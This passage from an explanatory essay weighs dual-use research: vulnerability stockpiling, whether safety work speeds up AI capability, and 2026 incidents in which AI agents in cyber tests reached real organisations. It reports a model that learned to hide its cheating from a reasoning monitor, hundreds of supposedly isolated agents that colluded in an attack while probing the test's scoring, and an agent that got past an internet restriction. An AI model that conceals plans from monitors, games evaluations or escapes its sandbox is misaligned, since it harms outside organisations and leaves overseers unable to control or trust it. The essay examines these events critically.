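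On these figures, a government that reports a flaw gives up a useful secret and usually closes a hole that no one else knew about. But Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris estimated a higher rate of rediscovery in *Taking Stock* (2017). They examined more than 4,000 flaws in browsers and other widely used software, and found that someone else discovered 15% to 20% of them within a year. The samples may explain the difference, since many people search popular open-source programs for flaws, while the flaws RAND studied had already survived as secrets.

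The difference becomes large over five years. If others find 5.7% of the remaining secret flaws each year, a flaw has about a 25% chance of being found by someone else. At 15% a year, the chance is 56%. RAND's 5.7% is also probably too low to account for rivals who keep their discoveries quiet, because Ablon and Bogart could count only discoveries that became public.

Neither study measures the risk of theft, which led to WannaCry. If an agency holds 50 flaws, outsiders find about three a year at RAND's rate, and software companies can repair them one at a time. If there is also a 5% chance each year that someone steals the whole collection, theft exposes an average of only two and a half flaws a year. But all 50 would become dangerous on the same day, so the average understates the risk of holding a large collection.

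In November 2017 the White House published the rules that officials from several agencies, including some responsible for protecting computers, use to decide which flaws to keep secret. The 2017 estimates are probably out of date, because AI models find flaws much faster and separate groups can find the same ones, as they did in PHP. A flaw is less likely to stay secret when many people can afford such a search, which strengthens the case for telling the manufacturer.

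### Whether safety research makes AI more capable

AI safety researchers can help the wrong side even if no one steals their work, because the methods they publish may also make models more useful. The best-known example is learning from human feedback. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), Long Ouyang, Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a small model trained this way to answers from a model more than 100 times larger that was not. Later that year, OpenAI used a similar method to make ChatGPT, the chatbot that alarmed Google.

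Paul Christiano, who had helped to develop the method, defended the work in early 2023. He thought rivals would soon have adopted it anyway and had other ways to fix the most obvious faults. His rough guess was that his years at OpenAI had brought powerful AI closer by days. He also argued that safety researchers learn more from a simple method that people actually use, including from its failures, than from speculating about a better one.

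He was judging his own work, and nobody can check a guess about what rivals would have done. His guess now looks somewhat low, because companies get much of their progress from training models by reward after pretraining. The rewards often involve no human judgement, such as whether a program runs, but work on human feedback probably gave companies some of the necessary skills and software. His argument that someone else would have done it still applies to much of this, though it has the weaknesses Rogero found.

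In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren, Steven Basart and colleagues combined dozens of models' results on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into one score for general ability, then checked how closely results on safety tests followed it. Some followed it closely. The correlation was about 0.8 for a popular test of truthfulness, so a company could improve its "safety" result by building a bigger model. But on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models scored as more dangerous.

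Remmelt Ellen uses "safety-washing" for companies that hire safety staff to look responsible, while Ren and colleagues use it for presenting ordinary gains in ability as progress on safety. Their correlations suggest that safety researchers should spend their time on problems that don't shrink by themselves as models improve. The correlations don't show that safety research causes the gains in ability, and a truthful model is worth having however a company makes it truthful.

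Work that makes AI safer can be hard to separate from work that makes it more capable. In 2025 Bowen Baker, Joost Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating. They used a weaker model to monitor its reasoning and penalised the model being trained when it planned to cheat. With a little of this training, the model cheated less and solved more of the tasks properly, which made it both safer and more capable. With too much, it went on cheating but stopped writing its plans down, which made the cheating harder to detect.

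The automated researchers that Chen and colleagues tested in 2026 raise the same problem. An agent that can invent and test a training method for honesty could use much the same skills to make a model better at programming. Other safety work is less likely to speed up progress. For instance, protecting a model from theft gives a rival's engineers almost nothing to copy.

### Tests that reached real organisations

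Before releasing a model, companies test how well it can break into computers, usually by giving it a practice target. In 2026 several of these tests harmed real organisations.

Anthropic disclosed in July that three of its models had broken into three organisations during tests that its staff had set up wrongly, some as early as April. Harmful software from one model ran on 15 outside systems, Anadolu Agency reported. The company disclosed a fourth incident in September. The July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was larger. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test's scoring worked.

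Researchers run such tests to learn about a danger before it can hurt anyone, but in these cases the danger reached outsiders through the tests themselves. A badly configured test is an ordinary laboratory accident. Better checklists may not prevent a different kind of failure, in which hundreds of agents pass messages that their developer believed they could not send.

Anthropic stopped cyber tests by outside groups and suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks while it improved its controls. OpenAI tightened its own controls and, in addition to the longer pauses in training, halted internal work on its next model wherever those controls fell short. But Press Trust of India reported that in September another OpenAI agent got past a restriction on internet access during training, so the first changes hadn't been enough.

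Defenders have also gained a lot from these models. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release, helped companies such as Mozilla find and fix flaws in their own products. If even a few of those flaws would have led to an attack like WannaCry, the benefit is much larger than the known harm from the tests.

That comparison is a little unfair, because Mozilla's repairs didn't depend on careless testing. A company could have had the same benefits while keeping its test agents off the internet. The tests would be less realistic and might underestimate what a model can do to a real network. After the summer's incidents, that drawback seems acceptable in tests of the most capable models.

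### What favours the defence

Defensive research is safest when people can repair the weakness quickly. Many browsers update themselves within days, but a hospital may run a scanner on an old version of Windows for years because nobody wants to take it out of use or pay for a replacement. Biological defenses take longer still. Covid vaccines were designed in days, but people outside trials waited eleven months for the first approved doses, and most of the world waited much longer.

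Secure storage matters most for things a thief can copy. Inspectors can weigh a country's plutonium and notice that some is missing, but when the Shadow Brokers' source copied the National Security Agency's tool, the agency still had the original. Bacteria also multiply, so a full flask doesn't prove that nobody has taken any. For such things, recording who had access and not letting anyone work alone may do more good than counting the stock.

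The number of holders of a dangerous technology can matter as much as how careful each one is. Suppose a laboratory has a 1% chance each year of a serious leak. Five laboratories like this have about a 40% chance of at least one leak in ten years, and fifteen have about a 78% chance. To bring the risk back to 40%, each of the fifteen would have to cut its yearly chance of a leak to about a third of 1%. But restricting a defensive tool to a few holders leaves most people without its protection. Glasswing, for example, left out the owners of small websites.

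Finally, some harms are easier to undo than others. After WannaCry, organisations with good backups restored their files, although patients whose appointments they had cancelled couldn't get the time back. A company can change stolen passwords, but it can't recall a powerful model once others have copied it. Ana could improve the storage at her laboratory, make sure nobody handles the virus alone, and argue for doing the work at one site instead of five. If the virus still escaped and began to spread through the air, she couldn't bring it back.
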